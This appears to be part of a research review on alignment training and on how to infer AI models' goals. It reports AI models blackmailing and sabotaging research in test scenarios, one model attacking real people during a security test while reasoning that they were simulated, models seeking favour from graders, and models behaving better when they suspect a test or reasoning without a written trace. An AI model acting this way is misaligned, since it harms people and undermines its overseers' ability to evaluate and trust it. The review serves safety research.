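| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

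The second and third rows give the closest comparison between teaching actions and teaching reasons. In both, the AI faced dilemmas much like those in the tests and didn't misbehave. To get the explanations, the researchers added instructions to the prompt when they generated the examples, then removed them before training. They found a similar pattern when they cut every set of examples to the same size.

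The last row is more surprising, because the examples contained no actions for the model to copy in the tests. In the examples, the AI only talked to users about their dilemmas, whereas in the tests it had the dilemma itself and could act on it with software tools. Good advice was also not enough by itself. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

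Training on dilemmas like those in the tests also carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. On a broader, automated assessment, the experimental model trained on advice did better than those trained on dilemmas.

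Reasons helped, and so did descriptions of tools. Most of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Adding tool descriptions to such conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the task didn't call for any tools. The model's good behaviour may have depended partly on the absence of tools, much as a system trained to copy a driver can learn to brake in response to a dashboard light.

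Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and they report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results with a different model and different documents. The model scored similarly on realistic conversations and tasks whether the documents showed AIs behaving well or badly. Such training may work only with certain documents or models.

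Lindsey (2026) is also cautious. His team studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, and in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training carried over much better than others.

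Their results are good evidence that examples with reasons change behaviour more widely than examples of actions alone, but they don't show that the model now acts for those reasons. The researchers use "reasons" to mean the explanations the AI gives the user, and the poker models showed that a model can learn to write excellent explanations for moves that something else chose. The behaviour also improved here, but a general reluctance to do anything dramatic could have the same effect in these tests.

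One way to check whether a model acts for the reason it gives would be to remove that reason and keep the rest of the situation the same. Suppose a model refuses to open an employee's private messages and says the employee hasn't agreed. If the employee then agrees, a model that refused for that reason should open them, while one that has only learned to refuse will probably still refuse.

### Models that may have no stable goal

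All these experiments are meant to identify a model's goal, but the model may not have one. Anthropic's researchers have raised the possibility that AI systems will fail by being a "hot mess", taking nonsensical actions that don't further any goal.

Some evidence supports this doubt. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A goal of helping users or pleasing a grader would not explain this difference. The researchers suspect that under another name, the model imitates how AIs behave in stories in its training data.

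*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser connection between an AI model's beliefs and its actions than most models of rationality allow. During a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

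The model may give little weight to such harm, the belief it reports may not be the one that guides its actions, or no consistent belief may guide them. Training one copy to believe that the targets are real and another to believe that they are simulated could help distinguish these explanations. If one copy attacked much more often than the other, that would show that the belief matters. If the difference were small, the researchers would first have to check that the copies had absorbed their new beliefs.

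The o3 results suggest that a model can be at least partly consistent. When the late version was taught that the grader had a preference about loops, quotation marks or honesty, its behaviour moved toward that supposed preference, which mere inconsistency wouldn't produce. But the size of the effect varied from task to task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

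A goal that depends on the situation can still help predict behavior if the observer knows what it depends on. Suppose a model sides with the grader in 90% of coding tasks and 30% of conversations. The average across equal numbers of both, 60%, would be too low for coding tasks and too high for conversations.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared not to misbehave at all in Anthropic's tests, but it had noticed that it was being tested.

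AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on these findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

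A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis that comes closer to measuring the effect of this awareness. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal state reviewed recorded conversations with Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of the conversations they connected the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

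An experiment that changes the model's belief can show both. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. For half the comparison, peralice added an opening line to the prompt telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
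|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but a large difference to the newer one. This result comes from only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line might have reminded the model that shortcuts were wrong, without changing its belief about whether it was being tested. Adding the same reminder without mentioning a benchmark would distinguish these explanations.

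Højmark and colleagues taught beliefs through documents partly to avoid this problem, since a model is less likely to suspect that something is a test if it already believes it is true. They are unsure how long this will work. A more capable model might detect that the belief was planted and hide its usual preferences, as a poker player might bluff badly for an hour to mislead the table.

A researcher can examine the model's internal activity instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate another model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. They checked the translation by having a second model try to reconstruct the original activity from the sentences alone. In Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model internally represented its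 situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. A sentence can help with the reconstruction and still be misleading about what the activity means, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

Such methods matter more as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model tested, the figure was about six minutes. A model with this ability could also think about its grader or a possible test without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

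Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that wants to help people and one that wants to please its evaluators would both behave well in a test they recognised.
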